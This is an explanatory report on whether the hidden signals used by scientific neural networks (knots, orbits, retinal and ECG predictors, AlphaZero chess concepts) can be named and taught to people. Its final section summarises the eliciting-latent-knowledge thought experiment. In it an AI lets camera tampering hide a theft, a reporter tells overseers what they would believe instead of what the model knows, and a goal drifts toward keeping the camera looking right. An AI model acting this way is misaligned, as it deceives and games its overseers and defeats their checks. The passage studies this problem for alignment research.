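The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and far from zero if it leans a lot. The slope is about twice the signature. For one twelve-crossing knot, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of −18.6, and the signature is −8. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, as good as the original network's.

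### How the first conjecture failed

Writing σ for the signature and vol for the volume of the space around the knot, the team first conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂

This is false, although several large datasets supported it. Davies, Juhász and colleagues explain why in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021). Suppose three strands of a knot run in the same direction through a ring, and someone gives them q full twists. When q is large, the slope is −9q and the signature is −4q, each to within a constant, so the gap between the slope and twice the signature is about q. This gap grows without limit as q increases, but the volume stays below a fixed limit.

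Ordinary data would rarely contain such knots. Each full twist of three strands adds six crossings, so knots with at most 16 crossings cannot contain a long run of twists, and a random knot is unlikely to have one. The team found counterexamples by generating about 36,000 knots of a special form, chosen to break the conjecture.

What they finally proved is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

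|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

Here inj, the injectivity radius, is roughly half the length of the shortest loop that can't shrink to a point in the surrounding space, excluding the tube. Repeated twisting creates a very short loop, which makes inj small and the right-hand side large, so the twisted knots no longer contradict the statement. The mathematicians also proved a version that omits inj and instead corrects the slope for each very short loop that links the knot an odd number of times. They suspect c could be as small as 0.3, because the largest value any of their examples required was 0.234.

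The mathematicians also guessed from a plot that the signature has the same sign as the real part of μ when the signature is large relative to the square root of the volume. They later constructed a knot for which this is false, but they still think it holds for almost all knots.

### How much did the network contribute?

Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the network contributed little to the knot theorem. People chose the dozen invariants used as inputs, invented the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network showed only that three of the inputs could largely predict the signature. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have shown this too, because there were few inputs, millions of examples and a simple relationship. He also says he knows very little knot theory.

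The mathematicians' own account gives Davis some support. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* describes early scatter plots in which the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and the real part of μ. But it also credits machine learning with revealing that relationship, so it's hard to tell how much the mathematicians would have found from the plots alone. The relationship isn't linear in the three measurements, and a network can detect such a pattern before anyone has guessed its form. Other flexible methods can too, so Davis is probably right that the theorem didn't depend on deep learning.

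He accepts that the network did much more in the other result of Davies, Veličković and colleagues, which concerned a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain polynomial belonging to a pair of permutations can be calculated from a graph. Some of these graphs have 362,880 points, far too many for anyone to understand by looking at them. Saliency scores highlighted one type of edge more often than expected, although the network had no labels for the types. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph in two and a formula that gives the polynomial from the two pieces. They proved that every graph of this kind has a split for which the formula works. They also conjecture that it works for any split of the same general form, and a proof of this would settle the original conjecture.

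### An orbit model without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the force. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

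Vafa and colleagues tested how the model generalises from a few examples. If it represents orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a little extra training to learn any simple function of these, including force. They gave the model the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points badly.

They next trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used the formula-search program PySR to look for an equation that reproduced its predictions from the two masses and the distance. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². For five different samples of solar systems, PySR produced five different equations, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. As a control, the team gave a simple model the true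 masses, positions and velocities, and PySR recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the control model had the planet's mass as an input, while the transformer had only the orbits, which contain almost no information about mass. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, because a heavier planet is also harder to accelerate. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other. The missing information may account for some of the strange equations.

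It can't account for all of the failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which cancels the mass, and the predictions were still poor. They repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does depend on both masses. This time PySR found m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

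A model needs to learn only as much as its task requires. Vafa and colleagues found the same in the board game Othello, where they trained models to predict legal moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

### Searching for a formula one piece at a time

An earlier network did lead to Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and the large moons. Each body was a point in the graph, and each line between two points stood for a possible force. One small network calculated the force for every line. A formula search on that small network alone produced an equation equivalent to Newton's.

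The structure supplied much of the answer. Vafa and colleagues point out that it had Newton's laws of motion built in, which describe how forces change motion, so the network needed to learn only how strong the force is.

Lemos and colleagues fitted a network first because searching for a formula directly in the data wasn't practical. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with length. With three variables and the four operations of arithmetic, you can write about 26,000 expressions that use three operations, which is enough for m₁m₂/r², and about 3 × 10¹⁵ that use ten. A formula for a planet's whole motion would need a term for every other body, but the formula for the force between two bodies is short enough to find.

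Such a search could also cover the formula for a knot's natural slope, which uses five operations on three numbers, because there are about 31 million expressions of that size. A program might have found the formula without the mathematicians' insight, but they would still have had to work out what it meant and prove the theorem.

Formula search always returns its best candidate, even if the network follows no simple rule, so its output is only a hypothesis. Repeating the search on different samples, as Vafa and colleagues did, is a useful check, because an equation that changes each time probably isn't a law.

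### Kepler's answer instead of Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for the transformer's failure. The 7,000 bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the model has to learn from the data which ones are neighbours. The original model learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate distance, let alone force.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the positions during training so that the models would learn to cope with their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a model could use, and checked how well a weighted sum of its internal numbers could reproduce the force or the dimensions of the ellipse:

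| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's dimensions explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With a long history, a model can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two positions it can't, but for a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³

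Here GM is the strength of the star's pull, and the last term is the effect of the force. A model limited to two positions has to compute something like this term. But the models with a longer history predicted better, because fitting many points averages out the noise. Choosing a model by accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing one whose method was less like Newton's.

The fix may not work on the original problem, because every star in Liu and colleagues' orbit data has the same GM, while the stars' masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' simulations. A model can calculate a planet's speed from two positions, but it would need at least three to calculate the planet's acceleration and therefore how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls on it.

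Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for. Someone who tested the long-history model only for force would have found an imperfect match and might have missed that the model encodes the ellipse almost perfectly.

### When a formula can be found

A network can predict orbits well without using the short, exact law that governs them, since an ellipse fitted to past positions also predicts well. For aftershocks, a short formula matches the network's score, but it is a rough guide to risk, not a law.

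The inputs matter at least as much. The knot and aftershock networks received about a dozen numbers that experts had already defined, so a formula only had to combine a few of them. Coordinates also have a meaning, but dividing them into thousands of unrelated symbols removed most of it.

The cases also differ in how researchers can check results. The knot theorem is true whether or not the network used the slope, and the search for a proof showed that a conjecture supported by large datasets was false. Vafa and colleagues could recognise a wrong answer at once because they knew Newton's law. Aftershock researchers have neither a proof nor a known law, so they have to test their formulas on new earthquakes. Those tests will separate stress from distance only where the two give different predictions.

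## How often the hidden signal has been put into words

The mathematicians who studied knots ended up with a formula and a theorem. At the other extreme, nobody can even say which part of a normal-looking heartbeat reveals hidden atrial fibrillation. Most cases fall between these two.

The table compares 18 predictors. Shares recovered are on the d scale unless the cell is marked otherwise. An empty cell means nobody appears to have named a feature, measured the figure or tried to teach people.

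| What the model predicts | Performance | Best named feature | Grade of naming | Share recovered | Taught to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from colorectal cancer, from slides | AUC 0.69–0.70 | Tumour cells beside fat | Sufficient | 80–98% | Yes, 87–95.5% of patches correct |
| Breast cancer within five years, from mammograms | AUC 0.71 | Difference between the breasts | Sufficient | 75% | |
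| Aftershock locations | AUC 0.85 | Distance and slip, or one measure of stress | Sufficient | All | |
| A knot's signature | 78% correct | Natural slope | Sufficient | All | |
| Sex, from the retina | AUC 0.97 | Some forty measurements of vessels, disc and colour | Verified | 46% | Yes, from 52% to 66% of pairs correct |
| Sex, from an ECG | AUC 0.97 | Duration of the QRS complex | Verified | 26% | |
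| Detention, from mug shots | AUC 0.625 | Grooming and heavy face | Verified | 6% of variation in predictions | From examples only, 67% of pairs correct |
| Microsatellite instability, from slides | AUC 0.94 | Immune cells, mucus, solid sheets of cells | Verified | | |
| Alzheimer's disease, from DNA in blood | | Length of DNA fragments | Verified in 25 people | | |
| Antibiotic activity, from molecules | | A shared piece of the molecule | Verified | | |
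| Haemoglobin, from the retina | 68% of variation | Contrast of the arteries | Described | | |
| Race, from chest X-rays | AUC 0.98–0.99 | View, exposure and processing | Described in part | | |
| Genetic ancestry, from breast cancer slides | AUC 0.80 | The hospital's stain and scanner | Verified, as an artefact | | |
| Atrial fibrillation, from a normal-rhythm ECG | AUC 0.87 | | | | |
| EGFR mutation, from lung cancer slides | AUC 0.85 | | | | |
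| Heart attacks and similar events, from the retina | AUC 0.70 | | | | |
| Knee pain, from X-rays | | | | | |
| A planet's next position | Over 99.99% of variation | | | | |

In the row for sex from the retina, the 46% comes from the Japanese group's measurements, while Delavari and colleagues taught people five differences they had identified themselves. The protein language model isn't in the table because it uses many signals to predict hidden amino acids, and nobody was looking for one in particular.

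Researchers have named features that recover most of the predictor's performance in 4 of the 18 cases. In another 8, they have named features that account for a small or unknown part of it. They have traced the signal to an artefact in 1 case and have not identified it in the other 5. These counts describe the 18 cases and are not a success rate for the field.

Some of the placements are debatable. "Difference between the breasts" names a comparison, but AsymMirai compares features inside Mirai's network that nobody has described, so a stricter reader would count three sufficient cases instead of four. Race could partly belong with the artefacts, although the X-ray view can't be the main explanation. The single artefact row represents many similar cases, because 20 of the 56 predictable properties in the same study became undetectable once the researchers kept hospitals apart.

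Researchers have measured how much of the signal the named features explain in only three of the eight partly named cases. For the rest, the missing step is often simple. For instance, someone could measure immune cells, mucus and solid growth on slides and check how well these features alone predict instability.

### Weak networks are easier to explain

A feature can recover a high share of a network's performance because people have described the signal well, or because the network wasn't very good. QRS duration predicts sex about as well (AUC 0.683) as the fat feature predicts death from colorectal cancer in the later group of patients (AUC 0.682). But the fat feature recovers 98% of the performance of a network with an AUC of 0.686, while QRS duration recovers only 26% for a network with an AUC of 0.97.

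Even within a single task, the share of the signal that has been put into words depends on which network it is measured against. If the five differences that Delavari and colleagues verified are independent, their combined effect size d is about 0.55. That is 64% of the d of the team's own network, which trained on 3,306 photographs, but only 21% of the d of Google's, which trained on 1.78 million. Delavari and colleagues write that their much smaller dataset reduced the AUC by less than 20%. By their own figures, 0.97 for Google's network and 0.728 for theirs, the AUC was 25% lower, and d was two thirds lower.

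Named features also tend to account for a smaller share when the test is whether they reproduce individual predictions. For mug shots, the share for all the named measures together falls from 80% to 27%. For the difference between the breasts, it falls from 75% to a little under half, and for the fat feature, from 80–98% to at most about 60%. The share is higher for aftershocks, where DeVries, Viégas and colleagues reported that a few simple measures of stress explained nearly all of the variation in their network's predictions.

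### Why nobody knows the success rate

No systematic review appears to have counted how often explaining such a model produced a hypothesis that later tests confirmed. Vinuesa and colleagues collect examples from science and engineering to argue for the approach, but they don't survey its outcomes. They also warn that illusory explanations can create a false sense of understanding, so they want researchers to check that an explanation matches a real causal influence.

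A proper count would need a list of every attempt, including those in which researchers looked at heat maps, saw nothing they could describe and moved on. Delavari and colleagues kept a small list of this kind. They wrote down 14 hypotheses before measuring anything, and five passed both rounds of tests. If all 14 were false, the expected number passing two independent tests at the 5% level would be 0.035 (14 × 0.05 × 0.05). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the five passes, even though several of the five hypotheses measure nearly the same thing. But the list contained only what the team happened to notice. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures didn't lead them to examine the macula, although earlier studies had suggested differences there.

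Published cases aren't a fair sample of attempts. Journals and companies have more reason to announce a newly named signal than a failed search for one. Goodfire, for example, sells tools for examining models, and announcing a new biomarker helps advertise them. Researchers testing a new method also often choose a task with a known answer, as the MoPaDi team did with microsatellite instability, which adds to the number of named signals.

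Choosing famous examples creates the opposite bias, toward cases that are hard to explain. The prediction of race from X-rays became well known because radiologists couldn't explain it. Few people have heard of the network that detected smokers from their wide retinal veins, because that result wasn't puzzling.

Suppose, for example, that 100 networks beat chance, and experts recognise the signal at once in 50 of them, so nobody treats those as puzzles. Researchers investigate the other 50 and name the signal in 10. They publish 8 of the 10 successes and 8 of the 40 failures. The published success rate would be 50%, while the true rate would be 20% among the puzzles and 60% among all 100 networks.

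Researchers have also put more effort into explaining some signals than others. At least five teams have worked on how networks predict sex from the retina, but the Mayo Clinic study of atrial fibrillation didn't report even a regression on all the known P-wave measurements. A signal may therefore remain unnamed because it is hard to describe or because few people have tried.

### What the successes have in common

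In all four sufficient cases, a single quantity or short formula accounts for most of the predictor's performance, while the two sex predictors seem to combine many weak signs. This difference best explains the table, but the explanation is partly circular because researchers usually learn that one signal dominates only after they have found it. Removing parts of the input can give an early hint. No single patch of a chest X-ray made much difference to the prediction of race, which was a reason to expect either many small signs or a property of the whole image, and to stop looking for one anatomical landmark.

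The signal is also easier to put into words when the inputs are quantities that experts have already defined, as they were for knots and aftershocks. None of the other 16 networks had such inputs, and only two of those cases reached sufficiency. This is probably because identifying an important input of this kind also names it, whereas identifying an important pixel doesn't. The drawback is that someone has to choose the inputs first. For example, researchers can't use a network that receives only the stress around an earthquake to identify a property of the rock that matters.

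Altering examples has a good but mixed record of revealing the hidden signal. Morphing faces helped researchers identify grooming and heavy faces as features, and mirroring breast images helped them identify asymmetry. Repainting arteries showed that contrast affects the haemoglobin estimate. A heat map alone did not supply the description in any of the image cases. However, researchers found the fat feature by sorting real patches of tissue, and a saliency score was enough in the knot case. Altered images are useful when researchers don't know what to measure, but researchers still have to do the measuring.

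Testing features on separate data determines which ones survive, but it doesn't help anyone think of them. Delavari and colleagues kept their first sample small so that only the largest differences would stand out. They made the second four times as large to give real differences a better chance of reappearing. Four of the nine differences they retested failed to reappear. For the knots, the search for a proof was an even stricter test.

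More training data doesn't seem to make a predictor's signal easier to name. The atrial fibrillation network was trained on ECGs from 126,526 patients, and its signal is unnamed. The colorectal model used slides from 3,652 patients. A larger dataset usually produces a better predictor, but part of the improvement may come from weak signs that a smaller network would miss, and these are the hardest to describe. Researchers who want a first hypothesis may benefit from starting with a modest network, as long as they don't assume that a larger one uses the same features.

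Teaching people to use the signal is a separate problem from naming it. During practice with feedback, the ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study chose correctly in 74% of pairs and the non-experts in 80%. In the later test without feedback, both groups fell to 66%. A standard test of how well people learn to recognise unfamiliar objects didn't predict who would improve. The drop suggests that people can do better with constant correction than when they apply a learned rule on their own, though the practice pairs may have been easier.

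### Using a predictor before its signal has a name

Philosophers of science have long separated the context of discovery, in which researchers come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. The distinction matters here because researchers can get an idea from a network without using the network as evidence for it. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) builds on Duede's (2023) observation that deep learning models often guide researchers towards promising lines of work. If that is all a model does, nobody needs to understand its inner workings, because something else will justify the result.

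The knot theorem is the clearest example, because the network doesn't appear in its proof. The aftershock study is a weaker example, because most of the same researchers had tested the simple stress measures a year earlier. In that case, the network gave people a reason to take a known idea more seriously.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues ask why a network's hint should count as a reason at all. They treat the decision to pursue an idea as a comparison of costs and benefits. Researchers who pursue an idea may end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. If each outcome o has a probability P(o), a value to knowledge V(o) and a practical cost C(o), the idea is worth pursuing to the extent of

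Σₒ P(o) × [V(o) − C(o)]

Suppose that accepting an idea is worth 20, rejecting it 4, and remaining undecided nothing, and that testing it takes effort worth 3 whatever the result. With a 2% chance of acceptance and a 58% chance of rejection, the expected value of the test is 0.4 + 2.32 − 3 = −0.28, so it isn't worth doing. If a network's hint raises the chance of acceptance to 10% and leaves a 50% chance of rejection, the expected value is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The idea is still probably wrong, but it is now worth testing. A network can also make the test easier. Once software can trace retinal vessels, testing a fourteenth hypothesis takes very little work.

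Scientists have to estimate those probabilities, and they may overestimate them. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which the speed and ease of deep learning lead scientists to overrate an idea. If a hint actually raises the chance of success only from 2% to 3%, the test in the example is still a bad investment. Scientists could easily make this mistake with heat maps that look convincing whatever the network has learned. They can still waste years on a false idea even if keeping discovery and justification apart prevents them from accepting it.

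The distinction also doesn't cover uses in which the prediction is the final product, such as deciding who should wear a heart monitor. Sullivan's argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) is more relevant to these uses. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon, is a bigger obstacle to understanding the phenomenon through the model than opacity is.

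Sullivan starts with a very simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. The board ended up segregated, which showed that mild individual preferences alone could segregate a neighbourhood, but not that they had done so in any real one. Evidence for that had to come from surveys of real people, which were done years later and gave limited support. Knowing how a computer program moves the coins would not have added to this evidence.

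She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-website photographs, and can use grooming and poses to do so. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the photographs are very poor evidence for that theory. Sullivan concludes that the skin cancer network gives the most understanding and the dating-photo network the least, and that opacity can't explain the difference because it is about the same in all three.

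The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless, because most of the understanding in the skin cancer case comes from dermatology that predates the network. Gathering evidence about the link also tends to require some idea of what the network uses. Howard and colleagues exposed the hospital artefact in tissue slides without looking inside a network, but only because they suspected the hospitals. For atrial fibrillation, researchers can't properly separate a diseased atrium from the effects of treatment until they have a candidate feature to measure. Sullivan later says that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, not its inner details. That moves her closer to her critics, since finding those features is the hard part in most of the 18 cases.

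Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Sullivan likens them to toy models such as Schelling's, a comparison she also defends in *Do ML models represent their targets?* Jensen thinks they are closer to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity in the data without giving its mechanism. Schelling began with a mechanism and lacked data, whereas trained networks have the reverse problem, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty".

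Her term suits several of the cases better. Pathologists in Italy confirmed that patients with widespread tumour cells beside fat have a higher death rate, but nobody has shown why contact with fat should matter.

Whether scientists can name the signal matters more when a wrong prediction would do more harm. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that greater risk calls for both stronger outside validation and more transparency. A false alarm from the atrial fibrillation network may mean a few weeks with a heart monitor, which also checks the prediction. A false positive for an EGFR mutation could lead to the wrong cancer drug.

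## What these predictions show about translating the concepts of superhuman AI

Doctors can use a predictor that nobody understands as long as they can later compare its predictions with what happened to their patients. They can't do this check when people can't tell whether an outcome was good. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about this because future systems may act in ways too complicated for people to follow. If those systems also use concepts that people lack, translating their knowledge and goals into human terms may be hard or even impossible.

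### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. Information that a model uses but doesn't report is called its latent knowledge.

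An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activity. But people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter could learn to give those answers. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both get perfect scores in training if the human answers contain no mistakes. If there are mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. After a theft that people couldn't detect from the video, only the direct translator would report that the diamond was gone.

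Direct translation requires a mapping between the predictor's concepts and a person's. In one of the paper's examples, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. This mapping is easy because a program can search the points for the diamond and check which description fits. Nobody knows how complicated the mapping would be for a system with a much stranger picture of the world. In its announcement of the paper, the Alignment Research Center, which published it, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

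Answering people's questions is a smaller task than translating everything the system knows. People ask in their own words, so they need a way to calculate human concepts from the machine's concepts, but not the reverse. Someone can learn that a video is false without understanding how the machinery falsified it. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano says he will argue that even a limited solution would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. It would need to work only where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person.

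An AI's goals raise the same difficulty. An AI trained to protect the diamond might instead learn to keep the camera showing a diamond, and the two goals would look the same as long as the camera was accurate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to even narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful system.

### Whether different minds find the same concepts

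The mapping would be fairly simple if John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about them that matters on the other side of the room depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If X stands for all the details in one place, Y for what happens far away and f(X) for a short summary of the details, then f is a good abstraction when

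P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Once someone knows the summary, the remaining details don't help predict Y. Any person or machine that needs to predict distant events has a reason to learn such summaries.

Chess provides some support for the hypothesis. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could still calculate many human chess concepts from its internal activity. They also found several factors that people could interpret, using a method that didn't start from human labels. But AlphaZero plays the same game as people, which should make its concepts more likely to match theirs. A search for human concepts also can't show how many other concepts the network has.

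The colorectal cancer model is a second example of convergence. It relied on tumour cells touching fat, a sign that pathologists in Augsburg had described independently of the model.

Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that such agreement may not last. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat better ones have confused features, and models near human ability have clearer features that people recognise, but features may become increasingly alien as models surpass people. This is compatible with the chess result, since a program could learn all the human concepts and then add its own.

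*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. It argues that the two need new shared words for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. Mathematicians and pathologists did something similar when they coined "natural slope" and "tumour-adipose feature". A new word helps only if people can tell when it applies, which the pathologists could do after studying examples.

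In the last section, named features were sufficient in only 4 of 18 cases. This is weak evidence against the natural abstractions hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns summaries that help to predict many things. A network that only has to tell men's retinas from women's can use any difference between them, however trivial.

### Why a feature may have no name

A feature can remain unnamed for at least three reasons, each with different implications for translation. People may lack a word for something they could easily recognise. They may be unable to see a difference by eye, even though they could describe and measure it. Or there may be no description of the feature short enough for a person to state and apply.

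| What is missing | What would help | Cases that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Examples, followed by a name | Tumour cells beside fat, a knot's natural slope |
| Acuity | A measuring instrument | The darker ring around the optic disc, the length of DNA fragments, a hospital's stain |
| A compact concept | Possibly a long list of measurements | Probably most of the signal for sex in the retina |

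The sex signal in the retina appears twice because different parts of it seem to be unnamed for different reasons. "Darker" is an ordinary word, and people overlooked the ring because the difference is small and varies widely from person to person. The rest of the signal may consist of a hundred or more such differences. Hidden atrial fibrillation, EGFR mutations and knee pain don't appear because without a candidate feature, nobody can tell what is missing.

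Work on adversarial examples suggests a more extreme way for a feature to lack a compact concept. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice but large enough to change a network's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether these errors come from real patterns in images that people can't see, rather than from a malfunction, as many researchers thought. For example, they altered an image of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network only on such images, which looked mislabelled to people. The new network did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It could have learned this only from the invisible alterations, so those patterns must also occur in real images and carry information about what the images show.

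Some medical predictors may use patterns like these. The networks that predicted race still worked on filtered X-rays that radiologists couldn't recognise as X-rays. A network trained on heartbeats lost accuracy when researchers redrew the beats almost perfectly.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asks whether such patterns are worth investigating as part of nature or are by-products of how networks process images. The answer affects what a translation could achieve. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the sun was, even though it isn't an object in the scene. Similarly, a pattern in pixels could reliably predict a disease even if doctors could learn nothing from it about the disease itself. By contrast, each item in a list of a hundred weak signs means something, even if nobody can keep the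 whole list in mind.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training language models to state the rules behind their own predictions. They would score a proposed rule on examples with inputs xᵢ and model predictions yᵢ:

score = Σᵢ (1[the rule turns xᵢ into yᵢ] − 1)

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a perfect rule scores zero and each mismatch lowers the score by one point. Pres and colleagues add that the rule must be simpler than the model, because otherwise it would only restate the model. If a model uses no compact concept, there would be no such rule to find, and they don't claim that every scientific model has one. A perfect score also wouldn't prove that the model uses the rule, because another method may give much the same predictions, as it did for orbits.

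### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to transfer concepts from a superhuman system to people, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and the best human players don't, without deciding in advance what those ideas might be.

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with inferior ones it had considered. If AlphaZero chose its continuation because of some concept, that concept should be more active along it. They therefore looked for a direction v in the network's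 activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the chosen and rejected continuations. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions would pass, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually makes most of its entries zero. (In practice the inequality needs a small margin, because otherwise v = 0 would always win.)

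Most of the directions were not useful. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 97.6% of them failed a test of whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples. A second test kept only the directions that the network's activity on AlphaZero's games captured better than its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

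The discarded candidates may have been noise, familiar ideas or real concepts that are hard to teach, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The novelty test is also indirect, because a pattern can be rare in human games even if grandmasters understand it.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The preprint gives percentages without naming the players, and these correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

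| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If the answers were independent, that gain would be about 2.3 standard errors, so it probably isn't luck. The cause is less clear, because the new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned that AlphaZero tends to prefer surprising moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate learning a concept from learning AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues included such a comparison when they taught the weaker program, but not when they taught people.

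The results also varied by concept. On a concept that combined restricting the opponent with playing on both sides of the board, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another, giving up material for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed its move in a later one. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

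The concepts still have no proper names. Schut and colleagues say they are difficult to label without oversimplifying, and describe one only roughly, as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. But after seeing AlphaZero's continuations, the grandmasters could discuss the moves in ordinary chess terms. One explained that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn advance that White could later exploit. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. If so, the players lacked only a word for the concept or the habit of applying it, and the study doesn't test whether people can learn a concept unrelated to those they already have.

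Chess players are also unusually well prepared to learn this way, because they already train on puzzles with known answers. The short lesson on retinas also taught people something without a complete description, but the researchers named some differences for them, whereas AlphaZero's lessons consisted entirely of examples.

### How much the scientific predictors can tell us

Unlike the AI in the vault, the predictors in this report are narrow networks, most of them trained to produce a single answer and with no language to explain it. They don't pursue goals, so they provide no direct evidence about translating goals. Their answers are also already in human terms. When a network classifies a retina as male, people understand the answer but not the reasons for it. In the vault, the difficulty is getting an honest answer about the diamond, which people would accept without reasons.

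Most of the cases also involve limits of sight or measurement more than limits of thought. Someone who can't see that one retina has a slightly darker ring still understands what a darker ring is. Better instruments would help in such cases, but not with a system whose plans depend on an idea that no human has had.

Another reason for caution is that Olah's account predicts confusing features in mediocre models as well as in superhuman ones. The colorectal cancer network, with an AUC below 0.70, isn't superhuman at anything like general reasoning. Named differences explain less of the best retinal network's performance than of a weaker one's. That looks more like his prediction, but extra weak signs could also explain it.

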